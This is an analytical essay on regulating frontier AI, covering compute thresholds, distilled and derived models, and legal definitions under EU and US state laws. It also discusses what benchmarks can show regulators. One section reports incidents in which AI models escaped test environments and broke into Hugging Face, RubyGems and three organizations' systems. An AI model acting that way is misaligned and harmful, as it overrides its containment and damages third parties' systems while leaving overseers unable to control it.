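Developers can also use inference compute to train a better model. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. DeepMind started with a model that guessed at good moves and combined it with a search program that called the model thousands of times to look ahead. The combination played much better but used far more compute per move. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the combination's moves, which made the model better even without the search, and repeated the cycle.

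Training the model to predict the slow combination's moves was a form of distillation. With language models, the developer usually has a large "teacher" model answer many questions and trains a smaller "student" on the answers. The student needs less compute because it learns from the teacher's answers instead of having to extract the same patterns from raw text.

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the compute, according to the Epoch AI review. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 operations, its student would need only 3 × 10^24, well below the EU threshold. However, BERT was tiny by today's standards, and general test scores don't show whether a student kept a particular dangerous ability.

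The Center for Data Innovation lists three other ways to derive a model from an existing one. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, pruning removes the least useful ones, and sparse upcycling reuses the weights of an ordinary model to build a mixture-of-experts model. Ansari adds model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. In each case the developer starts with abilities that earlier training produced.

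A low compute figure is misleading for both efficient and derived models, but for different reasons. An efficient model needed fewer operations, while a derived model's figure leaves out operations that took place in another model's training run, perhaps at another company. A law could add the teacher model's compute to the student's, although New York has dropped distilled models from its act. Distillation requires a teacher, so it better explains how an ability spreads than how the first developer achieves it.

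### Anthropic's disclosure

Frontier models can fall below the threshold too. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some far fewer. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude took, and that many of the recent gains had come from better algorithms. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, covers the disclosure in detail in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

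At least one careful outsider, the commenter Vladimir Nesov, had overestimated it. He wrote in the backslashN thread that he had earlier guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 models, but after the statement he thought versions 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26. That difference is enough to change a model's status under California's law, and counts of covered models depend on estimates like his.

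McCandlish gave no compute figure for any individual model and didn't list the ones above the threshold, though Mythos may be among them. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's total supply of compute that Mythos took around 10^27 operations. Nesov also suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos by distillation. If so, the compute total for Opus 4.8 would omit much of the computing behind its abilities.

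Anthropic also has a stake in the debate: it supported SB 53, has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, and benefits from a reputation for efficiency. Outsiders can't check the statement. But McCandlish said that publishing the information hurt Anthropic competitively, and that a lower threshold would probably affect it more than most of its rivals. A company would have little reason to invent evidence for tighter regulation of its own products. The statement is good evidence that some frontier models fall below 10^26, but it doesn't show how common they are at other companies.

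### Too high and too low at once

A growing number of models are crossing the same threshold. Grok 3 was the first to pass 10^26, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation, which cites these figures, complains that a rule meant for a handful of systems will end up covering a couple of hundred.

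Developers are spending more, and each dollar buys more computing. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and operations per dollar grow about 1.3-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A run of 10^26 operations cost $104 million in 2024, by Clark's estimate. If operations per dollar keep growing at that rate, the same run would cost about $22 million in 2030.

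The projection could still be too high. CSIS counted only three models as of May 2026, although it left out those without a public estimate. Anthropic's disclosure also suggests that some developers will need fewer operations than the trend implies.

A fixed threshold can be too high and too low at the same time because legislators want it both to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability and to cover only the few most advanced models. Suppose 10^26 operations was the right threshold for both purposes in 2025. By 2027, at g = 3, the same ability would take only 1.1 × 10^25 operations, so the first purpose would require lowering the threshold to that level. If the compute of the leading models grew fivefold a year, the second would require raising it to 2.5 × 10^27, which is 225 times the lower figure.

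Whether 200 covered models would be too many therefore depends on what a model trained with 10^26 operations can do. If the best models of 2025 were already dangerous, most of the 200 would probably be dangerous too, because their developers would have used better methods. In that case, the law would also miss many dangerous models below the threshold. If those models were harmless, the law would burden many companies for little benefit. Even a law with a single aim would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, because developers differ in how efficiently they use compute.

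Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter essay written after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, described a dilemma for legislators. If they leave the threshold alone, cheaper computing gradually brings startups under the law, but if they raise it to spare the startups, they miss small models that have caught up with older large ones. When the essay was written, 18 months after the release of the original GPT-4, models with 8 billion parameters already matched it on key benchmarks.

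Experts have therefore recommended changes in opposite directions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Anthropic wants the American threshold lowered from 10^26 to 10^25.

### Who reaches the frontier first

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this and reply that compute still limits who can reach a new ability first. Models that need less compute for the same ability come later, and are often built using the first one. On this view, regulators need to find the few developers at the frontier, who use enormous amounts of compute.

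Spending figures support the reply. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic is therefore one of the world's largest buyers of computing, even though it says it trains most of its models with less than 10^26 operations. Part of this spending goes to serving customers, but developers also need compute for experiments and for generating training data. McCandlish, too, called compute an important foundation of AI research.

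The findings of Gundlach and colleagues support the same conclusion, since methods that work best at large scale favor developers with the most chips. Evidence on where new methods come from is more mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the compute used to train GPT-2. But among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. The catalog also leaves out failed experiments and closed developers' secret methods, so it probably understates the compute that frontier research requires.

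The reply is a good argument for paying attention to companies with a lot of compute, but a weaker one for a threshold on individual training runs, because Anthropic has advanced the frontier with runs below 10^26 operations. Much of its spending goes to work that isn't counted in any single model's compute total.

Being able to identify the first developer also helps only for a limited time. If others can follow once the compute needed has fallen tenfold, the delay would be about two years at the slow estimate of algorithmic progress and seven months at the fast one. During that time, regulators could learn from the first developer what the new ability involves and prepare for its spread. They can't extend the delay indefinitely by lowering the threshold. In Barnett's extreme case, somebody could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip, and regulation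 based on compute would probably become infeasible.

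## Legal categories that do not match the models

A compute threshold applies only to models that fit the legal category attached to it. Even if training compute tracked capability perfectly, a law could miss a dangerous system that is too specialized to count as a "foundation model", that its developer never released, or that consists of several models working together.

### Four definitions

The main definitions look at different things:

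- The EU's "general-purpose AI model" must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of tasks competently. The full definition, in Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.
- In California's SB 53, a "frontier model" is "a foundation model that was trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be "designed for generality of output", according to the text in AGORA.
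- SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed, had a "covered model": "an artificial intelligence model trained using a quantity of computing power" above the same threshold, at a cost of more than $100 million. The text, AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), also lists "derivatives", such as a copy "combined with other software".
- Executive Order 14110 of 2023 had a "dual-use foundation model", with at least tens of billions of parameters, that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

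Only the executive order defined its category by dangerous capabilities. Companies would have had trouble judging whether a model met that definition, so the order used 10^26 operations as an interim threshold for reporting.

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model only on DNA and protein sequences, and the model can design more transmissible viruses. SB 1047 would have covered it, because a covered model didn't have to be general. SB 53 probably doesn't, even though training used twice the law's compute threshold, and the model probably doesn't count as general-purpose in the EU either. The executive order covered such models with a separate, much lower compute threshold for biological data.

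### Four awkward cases

The table applies each definition to four kinds of model that don't fit neatly. The distilled model learned from the outputs of a frontier model, but its own training took only 5 × 10^24 operations.

| Case | EU AI Act | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | 2023 order (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | General-purpose; top tier only by designation | Not covered | Not covered | Might fit the definition, but below the reporting threshold |
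| Open-weight frontier model that another company fine-tunes heavily | Covered; the other company becomes the provider above one-third of the original compute | Original model covered; new company's status unclear | New covered model above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | Original model judged partly by what it could easily become |
| Agent built from several models and tools | Rules for models and for systems both apply | Probably judged one model at a time | Covered if it contains a copy of a covered model | Probably judged one model at a time |
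| Unreleased model used only by its developer | Disputed | Covered, but no transparency report until release | Covered from before training | Covered, with reports during development |

The distilled model is not covered by SB 1047 because every derivative on the bill's list is a copy of a covered model, and a distilled model usually has its own weights. SB 53 is harder to apply because it counts the original compute when a developer makes "material modifications" to an earlier model. If a developer removes half the weights from a large model and trains the rest on the large model's answers, the result could count as a modified version of the old model, with a total of more than 10^26 operations, or as a new model that used very few. Two equally capable models could therefore have a different legal status because their developers started from different weights.

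SB 1047 had the most detailed rules on fine-tuning, but they left a gap. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations or more made a copy a new covered model. Below that, the copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and the original developer had to take reasonable care to keep derivatives safe. At the chip prices Clark assumed in 2024, $10 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, the bill therefore treated fine-tuned copies as derivatives only between about 1.4 and 3 × 10^25 operations. If someone spent $1,000 on fine-tuning to strip out a model's safeguards, the copy would have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative, unless they also combined it with other software.

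An agent is a program that uses one or more models to carry out tasks, often with tools such as a web browser. The AI Act doesn't define "AI agent", but the European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an "AI system", so the rules for both apply. However, the compute threshold applies to each model separately. If a company links three models that each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, none reaches the 10^25 threshold, however capable they are together.

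SB 53 is similarly unclear about an agent built from three models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. The statute defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", so California could argue that the whole agent is one model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which is above the law's 10^26 threshold. The company would reply that it never trained the agent as a unit. An agent also makes responsibility for harm harder to assign. SB 53 excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm, so investigators would have to work out what each component did.

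### How the EU added general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the EU AI Act had no category for these models. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for others, such as screening job applicants. It imposed few or no new duties on most other uses. The EU regulates many products this way, requiring the manufacturer to state what a product is for and show that it is safe for that purpose.

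The same general-purpose model can write poems, screen job applicants and explain a virus, so its developer has no single purpose to state. Under the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, a company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model would have had to meet the requirements for hiring tools, even though only the model's developer knew how it had been trained and could fix its faults. OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months before the draft came out, so the drafters could have known about the problem, but few people outside the field were using such models.

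National governments had already begun to discuss general-purpose systems when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" to its version of the AI Act in June 2023. CSIS says the EU "scrambled" that year to cover generative AI, and reports that national governments' representatives were reluctant from the outset to put obligations on frontier developers. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The December compromise created two tiers, with basic duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk.

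The negotiators separated models from systems "to enable legal certainty", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, a passage from the Act's explanatory preamble. But they added the new tier for models to a law about products, and kept its central idea that duties depend on a company "placing" something "on the market". That works for a model that a company sells or gives away, but it is much less clear how it applies to one the company uses only internally.

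### New York's distilled models

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to solve the problem of distilled models with a separate tier for those that cost at least $5 million in compute. Legislators dropped that tier in the March 2026 amendments.

CSIS thinks legislators added the tier because of DeepSeek-R1, which it calls a distilled model, though that label is doubtful. DeepSeek made R1 mainly by applying reinforcement learning to its own V3 model, then distilled R1 into several smaller ones. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would make R1 at least partly distilled. A regulator would have had to settle that dispute to know whether the tier applied. The tier also required the teacher model to be a frontier model under New York's main definition, and V3 was trained with far too little compute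 to qualify.

The $5 million minimum could also have excluded distilled models, since the main reason to distill a model is to lower its cost. At Clark's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. If a student model needs 3 percent of its teacher's compute, as DistilBERT did, the student of a model at the 10^26 threshold would cost only about $2 million.

CSIS also objects to naming a single technique, distillation, in the rule. If developers found another way to make small models very capable, the rule wouldn't cover those models. CSIS suggests that New York's legislators "likely understood" this and dropped the tier for that reason. A simpler explanation is that they wanted to match California, since the same amendments replaced much of New York's definition with California's. No state law now gives distilled models their own tier.

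Michigan's House Bill 4668, which is still pending, could cover distilled models without mentioning distillation. As CSIS describes it, the bill would apply to a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all its models over the previous year. A rich company's distilled model could therefore be covered, but a small startup's would not.

### Does the AI Act cover models still being tested?

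In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The European Commission was in talks with both companies by July 31, according to Reuters (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

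The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

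The Act may give the companies a defense. Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service, and several lawyers think this covers the incidents. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test. Such a model affects real systems, but its developer didn't plan a real-world test.

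The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of the large pretraining run until they retire the model. It also told MLex that internal use, such as the two companies' testing, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately.

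Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had worked out a legal argument for covering internal models before the incidents. It has three steps:

1. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, and its definition of this includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
2. Under Recital 97, a company that builds its own model into such a system has placed the model on the market.
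3. An unreleased model that employees use through an internal coding tool, for example, is therefore on the market in the legal sense, and its developer has a provider's duties.

On this reading, the testing exemption ends as soon as the company starts using the model internally. A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo interprets it narrowly, by comparison with EU chemicals law, which treats small-scale scientific research under controlled conditions more leniently than product development. The exemption would then cover a small model that researchers train to study how deception arises, but not a general-purpose model that helps a company build its next product. Pistillo concedes that the comparison has limits, since some pure science, such as the work at CERN, is done on an enormous scale.

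The argument is plausible for a model that employees already use in their work, but weaker for one that the company is only testing. Pistillo also considers testing that precedes internal deployment to be outside the Act. Whether the Act applied in the Hugging Face breach could therefore depend on what else OpenAI was doing with the models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, in which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. If employees also used that model to write code or run experiments, it is much easier to argue that the Act applied. The words "in the Union" are another difficulty, because OpenAI is American and may have used the model only in the United States.

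Recital 97 of the EU AI Act supports both sides on whether models with systemic risk are regulated before they are placed on the market. In the text reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but the next sentence excludes models used before market placement for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The definition in the Act's articles omits the word "sole", so it could exempt more models than the recital does. A court can use the recital to interpret that definition but not to override it.

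Under the Commission's lifecycle argument, a developer that eventually releases a model has to manage its risks during development too. If the Act doesn't cover models that stay in-house, a developer that never releases its model might have no such duty. Whether a company broke the law during a test in July could then depend on whether it released the model in December.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing cases one by one "is not enough for legal certainty". Lagodinsky thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption covers escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, argued that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares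 that there was no clear consensus, and traced the difficulty to the Act's origin as product legislation.

The Commission has apparently already applied its view to another incident. Soares reports that it acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Act could only have required that report if it covers at least some models during testing. But the AI Office's strongest power, to have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, is of little use against a model that was never on sale, so fines would matter more. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

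*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that researchers routinely publish code and models alongside their papers, on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. The Act's drafters didn't account for this, and publication may take the work outside the research exemption. A university group that shares a model could then have duties that a large company avoids by keeping a more dangerous model private.

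SB 53 largely avoids this dispute. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Rules that name a product

Governments can avoid definitions by naming a product or company. In early 2025, governments including Australia, Taiwan, Texas and New York State banned DeepSeek from official devices. Officials didn't need to know how much compute DeepSeek had used or how capable its models were. An IT department could block the app the same day, and employees knew what they couldn't install.

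A company can try to get around such a ban by renaming its app, so some drafters extend the ban to the app's successors. The 2022 US law that banned TikTok from federal devices also covers "any successor application or service" from its owner, ByteDance. A bill in Congress to ban DeepSeek likewise covered successors from High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek.

Copies are harder to regulate. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 under a license that lets anyone modify and redistribute them. Within weeks, Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 on their cloud services, and the American company Perplexity had released R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. R1 1776 has a different name and developer and can run on American servers, so a ban on DeepSeek's app and its successors wouldn't cover it.

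Whether this is a loophole depends on the purpose of the ban. If a government is worried that DeepSeek's app sends employees' data to China, it doesn't need to ban a copy of the model running on an American server, which removes that danger. If it is worried about insecure code or hidden behavior in the model, the copy may have the same flaws. Banning a product by name therefore works best when the risk comes from the company or service rather than from an ability that others can copy.

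The US government has also restricted American models by name. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. Anthropic had given Mythos a restricted release two months earlier. The directive could cover Mythos without an estimate of its training compute. But a rival model that was equally good at finding software vulnerabilities would need a new directive, and the government would first have to notice that the model had this ability.

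The EU AI Act combines a list with criteria by letting the Commission designate individual models as posing systemic risk. Once the Commission names a model, its developer knows that the heavier duties apply. The Act also gives criteria for choosing which model to name next, which a list of banned products lacks.

### The case for loose categories

Defenders of loosely worded laws argue that legislators can't foresee what developers will build, so they should leave courts and regulators room for interpretation. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model gives them some support. Legislators wrote it in 2023 with chatbots in mind, and the Commission now applies it to agents without an amendment. The Commission's guidelines later added detail on which models qualify, according to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also change the compute figure in those guidelines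 without a vote in Parliament.

A more precise rule needs more frequent changes. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for its clear, narrow scope but predicts that California's legislature will have to update the threshold repeatedly as training becomes more efficient.

Precise rules are most useful when they apply to thousands of similar cases, because they settle the same question for all of them at once. Frontier AI regulation applies to a few dozen companies at most. The Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by September 2026, so it can plausibly examine cases individually.

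The research dispute only partly supports this argument. "Significant generality" is a vague phrase, but hardly anyone disputes that OpenAI's models have it. The trouble comes from "placing on the market", a technical term in EU product law. Decades of use have made the term fairly predictable for goods that manufacturers sell, but the term gives little guidance about software that can leave the developer's premises by itself.

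Companies also have to guess what loosely worded rules mean. OpenAI and Anthropic can pay lawyers to predict how the Commission will read the exemption, and can afford a fine if they are wrong. The academics in *Beware!* lack the time, budget and expertise to comply with the same rules. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its interpretation of the exemption, as Lagodinsky has asked, but only the EU's courts can settle what the Act means. If OpenAI challenged a fine over the Hugging Face breach, a final judgment could take years. Meanwhile, developers would have to plan their tests without knowing whether the Act covers them.

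## What benchmarks and tests can tell a regulator

Under the EU AI Act, a model above the compute threshold is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51, as reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), bases the assessment of these capabilities on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A regulator needs this kind of evidence to designate a model below the threshold for its capabilities, and a provider needs it to rebut the presumption for a model above the threshold.

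A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 publications on the flaws of benchmarks and concluded that people trust benchmarks too much. The researchers are at the European Commission's science service, but the views are their own.

### From a legal term to a score

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) borrows a four-step account of measurement from the social sciences. Researchers start with a broad concept that people understand differently, choose one definition, build a test to fit it, and obtain a measurement. A regulator has to add a step at each end, because the concept comes from a statute and the measurement has to support a legal conclusion.

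Suppose the EU's AI Office suspects that a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations has high-impact capabilities because it is unusually good at hacking:

| Step | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legal term | "High-impact capabilities" | The definition doesn't specify which capabilities count |
| Concept | Breaking into a company's network without human help | Experts disagree about what counts as help |
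| Tasks | 100 exercises on practice networks | Real networks may be harder, or have people defending them |
| Score | 62 exercises solved | The scoring program makes mistakes, or the testers used the model badly |
| Legal conclusion | The model matches the leading one, which solved 66 | The two models took the test under different conditions |

Comparing models' overall capabilities is hard because a model can lead in one subject and trail in another. If the AI Office averages scores across many subjects, a model that is excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else will look mediocre. If it instead looks only at each model's best subject, many models will match the leaders at something.

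Lawyers also disagree about whether high-impact capabilities are enough to designate a model under the EU AI Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that they are necessary but that a model must also pose "systemic risk", which the Act defines separately, although the wording of Article 51 seems at first to make capabilities enough. If the argument is right, no benchmark score could justify a designation by itself, and the AI Office would also need evidence about the harm a model could do on a European scale.

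Errors at different steps can compound. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, imagines a test of AI agents that loses 30 percent of the valid signal when someone writes the tasks, 20 percent when a program simulates the users, and 25 percent when another program judges the results:

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

The test would then retain less than half of the signal. The percentages are invented, and Caban presents the formula as a rule of thumb. He couldn't put a number on the judging step for any of the five benchmark setups he examined. But he does cite a study that found faulty tasks in 7 of 10 popular benchmarks for AI agents. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline-booking tasks.

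### Missing definitions and missing statistics

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A written exam on the rules of the road has some construct validity as a test of driving, but a person can pass it without being able to park a car.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, systematically reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, to 2,189. A language model removed the articles that clearly didn't fit, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 of those. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each benchmark, such as how its creators defined what they were measuring and how they picked the tasks.

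- About 78 percent of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 percent of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted one.
- Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.
- Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- About 53 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

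The third figure matters most for a regulator comparing two models. In the hacking example, one model solved 62 of 100 exercises and the other solved 66. If the exercises are a random sample of possible ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points, so the test doesn't show which model is better, though a regulator who saw only the two scores could easily think it did.

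Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to show how people can claim more than a test measures. They consider it a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics. Its creators also described it as a way to probe "informal reasoning ability", which is a much broader claim, since a model may fail a problem because it misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake rather than because it reasoned badly. A legal phrase such as "expert-level assistance" could similarly lead people to treat a score on biology questions as evidence of what a person could do in a laboratory with a model's help.

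When two reviewers assessed the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately. The review's sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, which probably include many of the dangerous-capability tests a regulator would see. It is therefore better evidence about the field's general habits than about any particular safety test.

### Tests with the same label

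One way to check a test is to compare its results with those of other tests meant to measure the same thing. If two thermometers rank ten rooms differently from coldest to warmest, at least one is wrong, or they are measuring different things.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and ranked the models by their scores on each. They sorted the benchmarks into 17 meant to test capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 meant to test aspects of safety, such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the better models all scored about the same and four because the rankings depended on how models formatted their answers. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are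 unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between pairs of benchmarks were frequently close to zero or negative. A model could therefore rank near the top on one bias test and near the bottom on another.

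A model's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates more closely with its scores on reasoning tests than with its scores on other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model, so a regulator may mistake an improvement in reasoning for a reduction in bias.

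Among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two tests were also more likely to agree if they shared a scoring method than if they were supposed to measure the same thing. Tests in which a language model judged the answers formed their own group.

Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety tests are bad. "Bias" may cover several different problems, and good tests of different problems needn't agree. But if a rule simply requires a "bias evaluation", a developer could comply with whichever test suits its model best. To prevent this, the rule would have to name the test or define the problem precisely enough to exclude tests of other problems. The study's seven safety labels concern how models behave, not abilities like hacking or weapons design, so it doesn't show whether tests of those abilities agree.

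### What general benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can measure something well and still be irrelevant to the law. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compares popular benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of advanced models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies from the Code and checks which of them each of 194,955 benchmark questions tests.

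People couldn't read that many questions, so the researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify them. They first had experts label a sample of 597 questions and compared three models' labels with the experts'. Gemini agreed with the experts most, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the question tests | Number of questions |
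|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Doing AI research | 0 |

The last three abilities are central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone can't provide the evidence the EU requires.

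The large numbers in the table may be inflated. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, accounts for 115,700 of the total, but its actual test has only about 14,000 questions. The count evidently includes the practice questions distributed with it. Most of the questions under "tendency to make things up" are ordinary factual ones, included because a wrong answer is a false statement.

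The small numbers are more believable. An exam question can't show whether a model could copy itself to another server, for example, because testers would have to give the model a computer and let it try. The check against experts provides little evidence about these numbers, though. The whole collection has only 17 questions about weapons, so the sample of 597 probably contained none and didn't test how well Gemini recognizes them.

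A bigger problem is that the study covers only six benchmarks, all of them general tests or tests of bias and truthfulness. Its survey of company documents lists SecureBio, a set of biosecurity tests that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used, but SecureBio is not among the final six. Nor are the specialized and often confidential evaluations that outside organizations carry out for developers. The study therefore shows that a company can report excellent results on the best-known benchmarks without having tested for loss of control, but not that nobody tests for it. A regulator that wants specialized tests has to ask for them by name.

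### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes questions from the test, or material very close to them. The model may then reproduce an answer that it couldn't have worked out. This can happen by accident, since developers train on much of the public internet and people post benchmark questions there. It can also be deliberate. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI included data from GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark when it trained GPT-4. Bean and colleagues report that when researchers wrote new problems similar to GSM8K's, models did significantly worse on them.

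Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is. How much this matters to a regulator depends on the ability being tested. A model that has memorized the answers to a mathematics test may not be able to solve new problems, but one that has memorized the steps for making a toxin can still pass them on to someone who could use them.

Outsiders often can't tell whether contamination has occurred. OpenAI used FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, to advertise its o3 model in 2024. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had paid for the problems, that both organizations kept this secret until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on them. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but the public had to take the company's word that it hadn't. Branford and Kraft also quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief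 AI scientist, who said that Meta's results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A regulator therefore needs to know which version of a model produced each score.

Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score about the same, often because the questions have become too easy for them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. The rate was not much lower for newer benchmarks, at 43 percent for those less than two years old compared with 55 percent for those more than five years old.

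Saturation can make the EU's definition too broad. If the leading models all score 98 percent on an easy test, dozens of ordinary models may do the same. All of them would "match" the most advanced models on that test, and the law would cover far more models than its drafters wanted. A saturated test also can't register a further jump in ability, because scores are already near the maximum.

A single overall score doesn't show why a model did well or badly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives the example of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Recent models scored much higher on it than older models had on the original, but the totals don't show whether the recent models were more capable or had seen the questions before. The paper proposes that evaluators publish each question, the model's answer and the score for that answer. A regulator could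 use those records to look for broken questions, or to check whether a model did suspiciously well on the questions that had been public longest. Comparing two models question by question would also usually give a smaller margin of error than comparing their totals.

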